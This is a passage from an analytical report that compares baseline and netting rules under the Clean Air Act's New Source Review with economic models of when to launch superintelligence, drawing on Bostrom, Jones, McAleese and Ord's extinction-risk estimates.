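The Act does not specify whether an increase is gross or net. The D.C. Circuit chose net in *Alabama Power v. Costle* (1979), as the same court recounts in *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). The 1979 decision held that a decrease counts only if it occurs within the same plant and at nearly the same time as the increase, and that EPA may ignore trivial increases. In *Chevron v. NRDC* (1984), the Supreme Court let EPA treat a whole plant as one source in areas with dirty air as well. It also required judges to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Later courts therefore asked whether EPA's baseline was permissible, an easier test to meet than whether it was the best one. The Supreme Court abandoned the deference rule in 2024, but decisions that relied on it remain precedent.

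The next dispute was over how to estimate emissions after a change to a plant. In a 1989 case, a Puerto Rican cement company wanted to replace kilns that ran 60% of the time with a cleaner kiln that could run much more. EPA compared the old kilns' actual emissions with what the new kiln could emit at full capacity, and a court agreed that the company needed a permit. But in *WEPCO v. Reilly* (1990), another court told EPA to forecast what a renovated power station would actually emit. EPA adopted that method for power stations in 1992 and offered it to all existing plants in 2002. In their forecasts, owners may leave out emissions from growth in output that the plant could already have handled and that is unrelated to the project.

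The choice between hourly and annual emissions reached the Supreme Court in *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy* (2007). Duke had renovated old coal-fired units so that they could run for more hours, which could raise their annual emissions without raising their hourly rate. A lower court had ruled that EPA must use the hourly measure because the agency used that measure in another programme with the same statutory definition. The Supreme Court disagreed and allowed the annual measure.

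If the cement works in the example could emit 2,000 tons at full capacity both before and after its renovation, the methods give these results:

| Comparison | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity with capacity (industry's proposal for the 2002 rule) | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Recent emissions with capacity (EPA's method before 1992) | 1,000 | 2,000 | +1,000 |
| Recent emissions with forecast (1992 method for power stations) | 1,000 | 1,500 | +500 |
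| Highest two years in ten with forecast (2002 rule) | 1,600 | 1,500 | −100 |
| The same, if a newer limit on sulphur in fuel would have cut the old emissions to 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,500 | +300 |

The last row reflects a safeguard in the 2002 rule, which bars owners from claiming credit for past pollution that current law would forbid. The baseline therefore depends on both what the plant emitted and what it was entitled to emit.

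### Ten years to choose from

Under the 2002 rule, most plants may use any 24 consecutive months from the previous ten years as their baseline, while power stations are normally limited to the previous five. Earthjustice's *Court Strikes Down Bush Rollbacks of Clean Air Act, Upholds Others* lists fourteen states and thirteen environmental groups among those who sued. The D.C. Circuit upheld the look-back period in *State of New York v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2005).

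The states argued that, in the ordinary meaning of "increases," a new engine increases a car's value if the car is worth more just after the engine goes in than just before, whatever it was worth ten years earlier. They made a similar point about a weather system that raises the temperature, and EPA answered that if the system arrives in the evening, comparing that night with the afternoon before it would be misleading. The states' lawyer conceded that a plant recovering from an unusual disruption might need an older baseline.

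EPA also had a study of nine polluting industries from 1982 to 1994, which found business cycles of three to eight years and recommended using at least ten years of data to capture a whole cycle. Environmental groups objected that a plant with a short cycle could choose among two or three peaks. This objection seems right, because the study supports looking at ten years but doesn't justify letting the owner use the highest two. An average over the decade would also have covered the cycle, but it would have made a plant returning to full output after a slump look like a growing polluter, which was one of the problems EPA wanted to fix.

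The two sides also disagreed about the practical effect. One study estimated that the look-back would let 1,273 large plants in twelve states emit nearly 1.4 million more tons. EPA replied that the study ignored netting and assumed, without proof, that plants would pollute up to their old levels. The states did not answer these criticisms. EPA estimated that 90% of the programme's benefits came from cases the look-back did not affect, and that newer legal limits already constrained 70% of the remaining plants. That leaves about 3% of the benefits at stake, if they are spread evenly.

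A past baseline can also reward pollution. Newmont, a gold-mining company, complained that if only actual emissions count, plants will keep emitting to preserve their allowance. The judges thought the rule was closer to "use it for twenty-four months in ten years or lose it". They accepted that EPA considered this a minor problem. It would be a bigger problem if an AI company's earlier plan served as the baseline, because writing a reckless plan is cheaper than burning extra coal for two years.

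According to the San Joaquin Valley Air Pollution Control District's *APR 1150 Major Modification Implementation*, California law prohibited local air districts from relaxing the federal requirements as they stood in December 2002. Plants in the state can therefore face both an older test and the current federal one.

### When one pollutant falls and another rises

The 2002 rule also exempted pollution-control projects from needing a permit if they substantially cut some pollutants and were good for the environment overall, even if they increased other pollutants. For example, an incinerator that destroys solvent vapour produces nitrogen oxides. If it removed 300 tons of vapour a year and added 60 tons of nitrogen oxides, the owner would need a permit without the exemption, because the threshold for nitrogen oxides is also 40 tons.

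EPA argued that Congress could not have meant to require permits for such projects. As a precedent, in 1975 the agency had exempted from a related programme equipment whose main function was to reduce pollution. But the D.C. Circuit struck down the new exemption in 2005, holding that the Act did not authorise it. The Act covers a change that increases the amount of "any" air pollutant, so a project that reduces solvent vapour but increases nitrogen oxides is still covered.

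The Act contains both of the tests that this report compares. For a single pollutant at a single plant, the owner applies a net-risk test, measured in tons of emissions instead of risk. Across pollutants, the Act works as an added-risk test, because a significant increase in one triggers review even if the others fall. The D.C. Circuit made the same distinction in 2026. Environmental groups argued that letting owners subtract decreases within a project removed the word "any" from the Act. The judges answered that there is no increase if the same pollutant falls by as much as it rises.

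The stricter treatment across pollutants is justified because, as with ozone and ultraviolet light, somebody has to weigh one harm against another, and here the answer may depend on who lives downwind. It does cause delay, which could discourage an owner from installing equipment that would have saved lives. But the court did not forbid such equipment. The owner can apply for a permit, and the regulator considers other environmental effects when choosing the required controls. Under this kind of added-risk test, an outsider examines the trade before it happens. A strict added-risk test for AI would go much further and rule the project out.

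### Units, records, time limits and enforcement

Netting works here because owners use a common unit, keep records, count changes within a fixed period and answer to an outside enforcer. The unit is tons of one pollutant a year, which engineers can measure or calculate from fuel and output. Combining AI's contribution to extinction risk with its effect on pandemics also involves a common unit, the probability of extinction, but no instrument measures it.

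The weak point of the 2002 rule was record-keeping. Owners who saw no "reasonable possibility" of a significant increase did not have to keep records, and in 2005 the court asked how EPA would find out if such an owner was wrong. EPA later required records from any project expected to reach half the threshold (20 tons for sulphur dioxide), and the court accepted this. Under the rules, a project that actually causes both a significant increase and a significant net increase is a major modification, even if the owner predicted otherwise.

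Under the five-year window, an owner can't offset new pollution with a boiler that closed long ago, but can still carry out a series of separate projects that each add 39 tons. This is a small version of the accumulation problem in the LessWrong essay. To address it, EPA offers a voluntary ten-year cap on the whole plant's emissions, which also counts small increases. In six pilot projects with similar caps, plants kept their emissions 27% to 83% below the limit.

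The 2026 ruling left a larger gap by upholding a 2020 rule that lets owners subtract emissions decreases when they calculate a single project's own increase, a step to which the five-year window does not apply. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, avoided a permit for two gas turbines at its Cumberland coal plant by counting later decreases, so the new and old units could run together in the meantime. The judges declined to strike down the rule as a whole but acknowledged that counting some delayed decreases might be unlawful.

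They also gave an example of how an owner might abuse the definition of a project. One change adds 30 tons, another adds 60 and a third removes 25. If the owner treats the last two as one project, the increases are 30 and 35 tons, both under a 40-ton threshold, although the plant emits 65 tons more. EPA's guidance is that the parts of a project should be "substantially related", but this does not bind the states that issue permits. The judges thought the existing definitions and the threat of penalties were enough. EPA (2024) had proposed a tighter definition, more records and a requirement that the decreases be enforceable, but the agency withdrew the proposal in July 2025.

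Enforcement has become weaker in some respects. National Law Review's *What's New in New Source Review?* (2026) reports that in September 2025 EPA restored a policy of generally not questioning owners' forecasts. That month it also stopped treating certain long-idle plants as new when they restart. A rule published in September 2026 limits EPA's power to reopen permit decisions when a plant's operating permit comes up for review. EPA has also proposed letting companies build shells and some foundations before they have a permit, which Bloomberg Law's *EPA Seeks to Loosen Air Permitting to Speed Up Data Centers* (2026) connects to AI data centre construction.

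Owners who expect EPA to accept their emissions forecasts still have to consider what a court would do if the plant's recorded emissions turned out higher. In 2026 a federal judge in Michigan ordered a $100 million penalty in a case against EES Coke Battery, which makes fuel for steelworks, and also held affiliated companies liable.

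## Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence with risky surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper released as version 1.0 in February 2026, Bostrom nets the dangers of AI against the dangers of doing without it. He measures both in years of life for people who are already alive. This common unit lets him compare them, just as plant owners can net one boiler against another because both emit tons of the same gas.

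The paper answers people who want to stop AI development, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies, since disease and ageing will kill nearly everyone now alive within decades. He therefore rejects the common comparison of AI development with Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play that game avoids the danger entirely.

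Bostrom's own comparison is with a patient who has advanced heart disease. Without a bypass operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a daily risk of death that starts small and grows. The operation might kill him, but if it succeeds he gains many years in better health. Whether he should have it, and when, depends partly on his attitude to risk, how much he would enjoy the extra years, and whether a better surgeon may soon be available.

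### How much risk the operation can carry

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He treats the launch as a single event, though he thinks a real one might be gradual. Without superintelligence, he assumes the average person would live another 40 years, roughly world life expectancy minus the median age. With it, he assumes medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. At that constant risk, people would live another 1,400 years on average. He calls the figure conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections.

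Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching then gives 1,400 years with probability 1 − *x* and nothing otherwise, so it raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing both sides by 1,400 shows that 1 − *x* must exceed 2.9%, so *x* can be as high as 97.1%.

The general version needs four quantities. Let *m*₀ be the yearly risk of death without superintelligence and *m*₁ the yearly risk after a successful launch. At a constant yearly risk *m*, the average remaining life is 1/*m*. Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching is better if (1 − *x*)*q*₁/*m*₁ is larger than *q*₀/*m*₀, which rearranges to

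*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀)

Bostrom calculates the limit for two life expectancies. The lower one is for a world in which ageing somehow remains untreated.

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Life no better than now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

On this measure, four and a half extra years outweigh a 10% chance that everyone dies. The limit on acceptable risk applies only to extinction. A misaligned system, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, might leave people alive, so Bostrom thinks the tolerable probability of misalignment could plausibly be as high as 100% on these assumptions.

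This is a net-risk test against the no-AI baseline, but it counts ordinary deaths as well as extinction, which is why Bostrom's limit is as high as 97%. When only extinction counted, a project's own risk could not exceed the background risk. Background extinction risk hardly affects Bostrom's result. A 3% risk of extinction per century is about 0.03% a year, compared with an *m*₀ of 2.5%, and removing it would add about six months to the average remaining life. Bostrom argues that superintelligence could help prevent wars and counter new bioweapons, but the 97% limit comes almost entirely from ageing and disease, so it is not evidence that AI would make humanity less likely to die out.

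For this analysis only, Bostrom adopts the person-affecting perspective, which ignores the later generations that extinction would prevent. He says that the results do not by themselves support any policy. In a forum version of the paper, he explains that he planned a second analysis aimed at minimising extinction risk but dropped it for length. In the copy on his website, he writes that it is "clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, but he changes "clear" to "plausible" in the forum version. The weaker word is better because the 1,400 years are an assumption.

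### When to launch

The patient can also wait for a better surgeon. In Bostrom's second model, safety research removes a fixed proportion of the remaining risk each year, but people go on dying in the meantime. His formula for the best launch date amounts to waiting until the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

where *r* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. (If research removes a proportion *g* each year, *r* is −ln(1 − *g*).) When research removes 10% a year, the formula gives 18.6%. Starting from a 50% risk, it takes 9.4 years to get there. When research removes half the risk each year, the best time to launch is after 3.9 years, at a risk of 3.4%. When it removes only 1% a year, people should accept any risk up to 69%, so a launch at 50% should go ahead at once. Very slow progress shortens the wait because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress shortens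 it because the work is soon done.

An 18.6% chance of extinction is still high, and in the same example another 28 years of research would bring it down to 1%. But by then 60% of the people now alive would have died, so launching at that point would give an average life expectancy of about 570 years. Launching today would give 700 years, despite a 50% risk of extinction. By this measure, launching today is better than a nearly safe launch in 37 years.

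Bostrom then makes the valuation of life more realistic. A discount rate makes a year count for less the further off it is. At 3% a year, the 1,400-year life is worth about 33 years and the 40-year life about 18, which cuts the limit in the first model from 97% to 44%. If life after the launch is twice as good, the limit rises again to 72%. He also allows for diminishing returns, since few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. These are the resulting waits:

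| What counts | Risk starts at 20%, falls 10% a year | Starts at 50%, falls 10% a year | Starts at 50%, falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life | 8 months | 9.4 years | None |
| The same, discounted at 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| The same, with life twice as good after launch | None | 6.7 years | None |
| The same, with diminishing returns | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

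Bostrom concludes that the best delay is usually modest unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. The waits in the last column range from nothing to 29 years even though the facts about AI are the same in every row, which is a reason not to rely on any one figure.

Bostrom's practical advice comes from another model, in which the speed of safety research changes over time. Before superintelligence is possible, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once a system is ready, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then a gradual slowdown. The best plan is therefore often to get a system ready quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He assumes the early burst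 of progress, giving reasons for it but no measurements. If it does not happen, the main remaining reason to hurry is the number of people who die in the meantime.

The pause is also meant to let developers respond to what they find. Bostrom models tests that a system fails with probability equal to its true risk, so a system with a 20% chance of causing extinction passes four times out of five. Such tests can identify a terrible system but cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. He adds that testing is of little use if decision-makers are unwilling to act on the results.

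### Longer lives in Jones's models

Earlier work had found that longer lives can justify large risks. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) started with an AI that only makes people richer. It raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, people should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer at a one-in-three risk of extinction. Many economists think that extra consumption loses its value faster than the logarithm implies. If a standard measure of risk aversion is 2 instead of 1, people should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%.

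Jones's second model has a single risk at the start. Society should accept the AI if welfare with it, multiplied by the chance of surviving, exceeds welfare without it. The largest tolerable risk is therefore 1 − *U*₀/*U*₁, where *U*₀ is welfare without AI and *U*₁ is welfare if all goes well. Jones compares an AI that only raises growth from 2% to 10% with one that also cuts mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

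| Risk aversion | Largest tolerable risk, faster growth only | Faster growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Higher consumption cannot raise the tolerable risk as much as lower mortality can. At a risk aversion of 2, even infinite consumption would raise it only from 4.9% to 7.1%. Jones explains that cuts in mortality are "in the same units" as extinction risk, since both change a person's chance of staying alive. Simple arithmetic accounts for most of the increase from halving mortality. He discounts the future at an effective 1% a year, and mortality of 1% brings the total discount rate to 2%. Halving mortality lowers the total to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more, and a 25% chance of losing everything exactly cancels that gain.

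Jones points out that this treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's own risk is the same. Many people would reject that equivalence, but Bostrom accepts it in a footnote, where he says that *x* could stand for the expected share of the population that dies. Read that way, his limit of 97% would allow a launch that was certain to kill almost everyone so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. A gamble that everyone shares is fairer, but losing it would leave no one to have descendants, so anyone who rejects the sacrifice and cares about humanity's survival should hesitate over the gamble too.

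Concern for people now alive also supports spending heavily on safety. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) notes that American policymakers value a life at about $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per head. Even ignoring future generations, he finds that most of his scenarios justify spending at least 1% of national output a year. If the risk of extinction is 1% and spending could remove half of it, the optimal amount is 15.8% of output. Someone can consistently accept a 25% risk for a longer life and still want to pay a great deal to reduce that risk.

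### Future generations

Bostrom's earlier work helped to found longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, so his choice of perspective surprised some readers. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accuses him of setting up a motte-and-bailey, which means arguing for a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim here is that the world should hurry towards superintelligence, and the modest one is that hurrying follows from a perspective Bostrom need not endorse. Häggström holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this analysis first and postponing the one that includes future people.

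The complaint is more justified against the analogy than against the calculations. Bostrom restricts the paper to existing people in its subtitle and again in his conclusions. But he also calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence, and a patient's death in surgery does not prevent all future generations from existing.

A small change to the first model shows how much depends on this. Suppose that the population stays constant and that future people live equally well with or without AI. Each further year of human survival then adds about one year of life for every person alive today. If all those future years together count for *F* years per living person, launching is better when (1 − *x*)(1,400 + *F*) exceeds 40 + *F*, which gives

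*x* < 1,360/(1,400 + *F*)

If humanity would otherwise survive for another million years and those years count in full, the limit falls from 97% to 0.14%. If they count for a hundredth as much as the years of people now alive, the limit is about 12%. Someone who cares a little about posterity should therefore reject most of the gambles the original model allows. Timing models that count only extinction also give low figures. For example, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

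Future people can also count in favour of launching, if success would improve their lives too. Jones describes a world where the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans. The population eventually doubles, so someone who values every generation equally would accept an extinction risk of up to 50%. In a related calculation with very little discounting, the tolerable risk is above 90% if AI halves mortality. Without the fall in mortality, the tolerable risk drops towards zero as discounting disappears.

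These results assume that future generations could not get longer lives any other way. If safer AI or better medicine could provide them a century later, the present generation would be risking the entire future to get that benefit sooner. This risk is harder to justify the more of the future someone takes into account.

Bostrom considers people's concern for others, but only for those already alive. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, and young people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake, so he expects the two effects to roughly cancel out. Häggström objects that this leaves out his own concern for people not yet born.

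### Consent

A surgeon needs the patient's consent, and Häggström criticises Bostrom for not mentioning this. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, though he doesn't require everyone's agreement because that would amount to a ban. He doubts that a majority would agree. He suspects that most people, if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd and not accept even 1%. He cites no survey to support this guess. If he is right, however, a developer who launched superintelligence to raise people's life expectancy would be overriding their wishes for their own supposed good.

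Bostrom's disclaimer about policy is the closest the paper comes to an answer. A defender could add that a ban is also imposed on people who haven't agreed to it, such as a dying person who would gladly take the risk for a possible cure. A majority vote would decide for them too. In ordinary medicine each patient can choose separately, but launching superintelligence would affect everyone, not only those who volunteered.

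Launching superintelligence and waiting both impose on people, but consent matters more for launching. A right not to have strangers gamble with one's life is easier to defend than a right to have them build a dangerous machine that might save it. Similarly, doctors may not perform a risky operation on a crowd just because the average member would benefit. Still, the deaths during the wait are a real loss to people who would have accepted the risk.

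### The old and the young

Bostrom agrees that people have different interests in the launch date, and his timing formula shows how much the best date can vary. Suppose again that the risk starts at 50% and that research removes 10% of it a year. The best time to launch is now for someone who can expect eight more years of life. For someone who can expect sixty more years, the best time is in about 13 years, when the older person has only a one-in-five chance of still being alive. The best date for a real twenty-year-old would be even later, because the formula assumes a constant risk of death throughout life, and young people seldom die in the next decade or two.

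Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain. What he calls the "full cup" view, that it is bad to die before about seventy but not much better to live far beyond it, would instead give the young the stronger claim and delay the launch until the risk is low. Bostrom replies that extra years look unattractive in old age because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged eighty and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it does not show how to weigh their hopes against the sixty years that a young person could lose.

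Bostrom also assumes in his models that everyone receives the longer life. He mentions that citizens of the leading country, or the people who build the system, might gain more than others, but he leaves this aside. If only a tenth of the population received the treatment and everyone else lived as now, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years and the limit would still be 77%, even though nine people in ten would face that risk without living any longer.

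### A ban that ends

The 97% limit comes from comparing launching now with never launching, but many people who want a ban would eventually lift it. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration but seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay. The first model leaves out the option of launching later, much as EPA's asbestos baseline left out better workplace controls.

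Suppose instead that the alternative is a twenty-year ban, after which superintelligence is perfectly safe. About 39% of the people now alive would die during the ban, and average life expectancy would be 865 years. Launching now would have to offer a life expectancy above 865 years instead of 40, so the largest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 38%. With a ten-year ban, the limit is about 21%. Few people expect perfect safety by a set date, and a smaller improvement in safety would leave the limit higher. These figures still exclude future generations, so the change comes entirely from the baseline.

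Medical progress would further reduce the harm of waiting. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that, even without superintelligence, age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. A fifty-year delay would then harm existing people about as much as a ten-year delay would today. He thinks this scenario is more plausible if superintelligence is several decades away, but adds that specialised AI might also produce a treatment this effective.

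Bostrom objects that a temporary ban might never end. He compares the world to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait another minute. Each time the launch date arrived, the people in charge could find the same reasons to postpone it. If they were always fairly young and healthy, postponing might be in their interest every time. He thinks competition between developers would probably prevent this, but a single dominant developer or a strict international treaty would remove that competition.

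The LessWrong essay's argument about promising to draw a line later has the same structure, and neither argument includes a probability. The probability matters a lot in Bostrom's model. If the twenty-year ban has a one-in-five chance of becoming permanent, the largest acceptable risk from launching now rises from 38% to 50%.

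## When to build AI if other extinction risks keep running

If only extinction counts, deaths from ageing and disease give no reason to hurry. Waiting to build superintelligence is still risky, because something else might wipe out humanity in the meantime. The best launch date then depends on how fast that background risk builds up and how fast the risk from AI falls.

A *state risk* comes from staying in a vulnerable condition, and it accumulates over time. A large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because there is an extra year for it to happen. A *transition risk* comes from moving to a new condition, such as a world with superintelligent AI, and it arises during the move or soon after. According to *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bostrom appears to have originated the distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where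 he called the second kind "step risk". Toby Ord, another philosopher, used the term "transition risk" in *The Precipice* (2020), a survey of threats to humanity's future.

The same danger can involve both a yearly and a one-time probability. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) gives the example of asteroids, where there is a yearly chance that one causes extinction and a one-time chance that a particular hit causes it.

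Delay increases the total danger from every state risk, but it reduces a transition risk only if people use the time to make the transition safer. The forum entry says that natural risks tend to be state risks and human-made ones transition risks. Since human-made risks are much larger, it concludes that most of the danger comes from transitions. This conclusion is hasty, because nuclear war is a human-made state risk whose probability accumulates for as long as the weapons exist.

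### The launch rule

The deployment model mentioned in the last section, which found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, combines the two kinds of risk. Let *d* be the background risk per year. Let *p* be the probability that launching superintelligence causes extinction, which starts at *p*₀ and falls at a rate *r* as safety research proceeds. Suppose that a successful launch removes all background risk. If the launch happens after *t* years, humanity has to survive first the wait and then the launch:

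chance of survival = e^(−*dt*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))

Waiting slightly longer lowers the first factor at the rate *d* and raises the second at the rate *rp*/(1 − *p*). Early on, when *p* is high, the gain is larger than the loss. The best moment to launch is when the two are equal:

*d* = *rp*/(1 − *p*), which rearranges to *p* = *d*/(*r* + *d*)

The formula has the same form as the one in Bostrom's life-expectancy model, but *d* is humanity's yearly risk of extinction instead of a person's yearly risk of death. Because this *d* is far smaller, the acceptable risk is too.

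Suppose AI risk starts at 10% and falls by 5% a year, and background risk is 0.1% a year. Humanity should launch when AI risk has fallen to 0.001/0.051, or 1.96%, which takes about 33 years.

| Launch date | AI risk at launch | Chance of surviving both the wait and the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10% | 90.0% |
| In 20 years | 3.7% | 94.4% |
| In about 33 years | 1.96% | 94.9% |
| In 50 years | 0.8% | 94.3% |
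| In 100 years | 0.07% | 90.4% |

Launching AI fifteen years before or after the best date loses only about half a percentage point. Launching now loses five points, and waiting a century loses nearly five.

If background risk is only 0.01% a year, launch should wait until AI risk falls to 0.2%, which takes about 78 years. Cutting the background risk to a tenth adds only 46 years to the wait because AI risk halves every 14 years in this example. The starting AI risk affects how long it takes to reach the threshold, but not the threshold itself. If AI risk started at 50%, the wait in the first example would be 65 years.

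Few people would expect AI to remove every other danger. If it removed half of a background risk of 0.1% a year, only that half would count against waiting. The threshold would be 0.0005/0.0505, or 0.99%, and the wait about 46 years. If AI raised the other risks, launching would never be worthwhile in this model, since it would add one danger and worsen the rest. An AI might also stay dangerous after launch, like the one in Jones's first model, which carries a 1% risk for each year of use. Launching such an AI would never be worthwhile either if its yearly risk were higher than the background risk it removed.

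If *d* stays constant, extinction without superintelligence becomes certain in the very long run, so a launch is eventually worth attempting however dangerous it is, as long as it has some chance of success. But if people found other ways to reduce background risk, so that all future background risk added up to 1%, an AI whose own risk could never be brought below 2% would not be worth launching at any date. The answer also depends on the period studied. In the first example, never launching gives a better chance of survival over any period shorter than about 52 years.

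The AI risk that the rule allows also depends on who is deciding. A government that fears nuclear attack might put the risk to its own survival at 1% a year, and by the same formula it would accept an AI risk of up to 16.7%. Safety research could then do harm by bringing a launch forward. If a published technique cut the risk of that government's system from 30% to 15%, the government would launch at once, at a risk several times higher than humanity should accept. Without the technique, it would have waited only about 12 years and then launched at 16.7%. Publishing therefore raises total risk only if something better would have happened during those 12 years, such as a peace agreement or a launch by a more careful developer.

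### How AI risk falls during the wait

The figure of 5% a year is an assumption. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), McAleese tries to estimate how the risk from AI changes over time. He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an *existential catastrophe*, meaning extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. He also guesses that each year of research on alignment (giving AI the goals its makers intend) removes about one percentage point, which would bring the risk close to zero in about 50 years. He calls both guesses very uncertain but thinks the right order of magnitude is enough, because the risks he is comparing differ by factors of hundreds or thousands.

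His comparison of yearly changes holds even with sizable errors, but the best launch date depends heavily on how AI risk falls over time. If it falls in a straight line from 50% to zero over 50 years and background risk is 0.1% a year, the best plan is to wait the full 50 years and launch at no risk, with a 95% chance of surviving until then. If research instead removes 2% of the remaining risk each year, progress starts at the same one percentage point a year but slows down. The best plan is then to wait about 118 years and launch at a risk of 4.8%, and the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is only 85%.

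McAleese prefers the straight line because he expects growing numbers of researchers to make up for diminishing returns. This is doubtful once the risk is low. Going from 2% to 1% halves the risk and probably requires finding faults that earlier work missed, while going from 50% to 49% barely changes it.

AI risk could also rise during a delay. McAleese describes a "hardware overhang", in which computers become so cheap and powerful during the delay that many small groups could build superintelligence. More competitors would make a race harder to control, and poorly funded ones might have no safety staff. A war between great powers could also raise AI risk by ending cooperation between governments. If delay makes AI more dangerous, *r* is negative, and waiting increases both AI risk and the risk of extinction from other causes.

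Other dangerous technologies complicate the timing because they may arrive on particular dates. Suppose that background risk is negligible until year 40, when a new biotechnology will pose a one-off 5% risk of extinction that superintelligence could prevent. If AI risk starts at 10% and falls by 5% a year, it will be 1.4% just before year 40, and launching superintelligence then is safer than facing the biotechnology without it. If AI risk starts at 50% and falls by 2% a year, it will still be 22%, and humanity should face the biotechnology first. McAleese points out that bringing AI forward to get the right sequence also leaves less time for alignment research. He prefers what Bostrom called differential technological development, which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This could produce the safer sequence without rushing AI, but he concedes that the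 necessary coordination may be hard to achieve.

### Estimates of the background risk

Ord gave the best-known estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. McAleese sorts them into state risks and transition risks.

| Cause | Ord's estimate for the next century | Kind of risk |
|---|---|---|
| All natural causes together | 1 in 10,000 | State |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | State |
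| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | State |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | State |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | State |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Transition |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | Transition |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | Transition |
| AI with goals that conflict with humanity's | 1 in 10 | Transition |

Toby Ord's risk estimates are his own judgements after surveying the evidence. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* reports that he asked readers not to treat them as objective or precise, and that he meant them to show the right order of magnitude. His figure for AI already allows for serious efforts to make it safe.

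Ord put the total, including AI, at one in six. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) describes this as the probability of human extinction, but it also covers outcomes that people would survive, such as an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. The probability of extinction alone must be lower, by an amount that probably depends on the cause, since climate change seems more likely to leave survivors than a superintelligence that aims to kill everyone.

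Growiec and Prettner report that in February 2025, the mean forecast on Metaculus, a website that collects and scores its users' predictions, was a 9% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100. AI accounted for about 8 percentage points of this, leaving roughly one point for everything else. The economists note that forecasters can safely predict survival because nobody will collect points for correctly predicting extinction. This bias would lower the estimates for both AI and other causes. The psychologist Mandel (2023) examined published forecasts and opinion data and likewise found that people saw a greater risk of catastrophe or extinction from human-level AI than from other existential risks.

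Only natural extinction risk can be estimated from a long record. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites work by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who used the history of large natural catastrophes and how long other mammal species typically survive to put the natural risk below one in 870,000 a year. Ord's figure of 1 in 10,000 a century, or one in a million a year, is close to that limit. No similar record exists for human-made risks. Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for only about eighty years, and engineered pandemics on the scale Ord has in mind have never happened.

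The following waits come from putting these figures into the launch rule, again with an AI risk that starts at 10% and falls by 5% a year. The calculation assumes that AI would remove all of the risk in question and that this risk is spread evenly over time.

| Background risk | Rate per year | AI risk at the best launch date | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural extinction, upper limit | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 168 years |
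| Ord's state risks | 0.003% | 0.06% | 101 years |
| Metaculus, all causes except AI | 0.013% | 0.27% | 72 years |
| Ord, all causes except AI | 0.09% | 1.8% | 34 years |

The rows measure different events. Ord's rows include non-fatal catastrophes and the Metaculus row includes near-extinction, so anyone relying on a row's result would first need to define AI risk in the same way. Spreading Ord's transition risks evenly is also artificial, for the reason given in the biotechnology example. The table is most useful for showing how the answer changes across estimates that differ by a factor of almost a thousand.

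### Whether the background risk justifies haste

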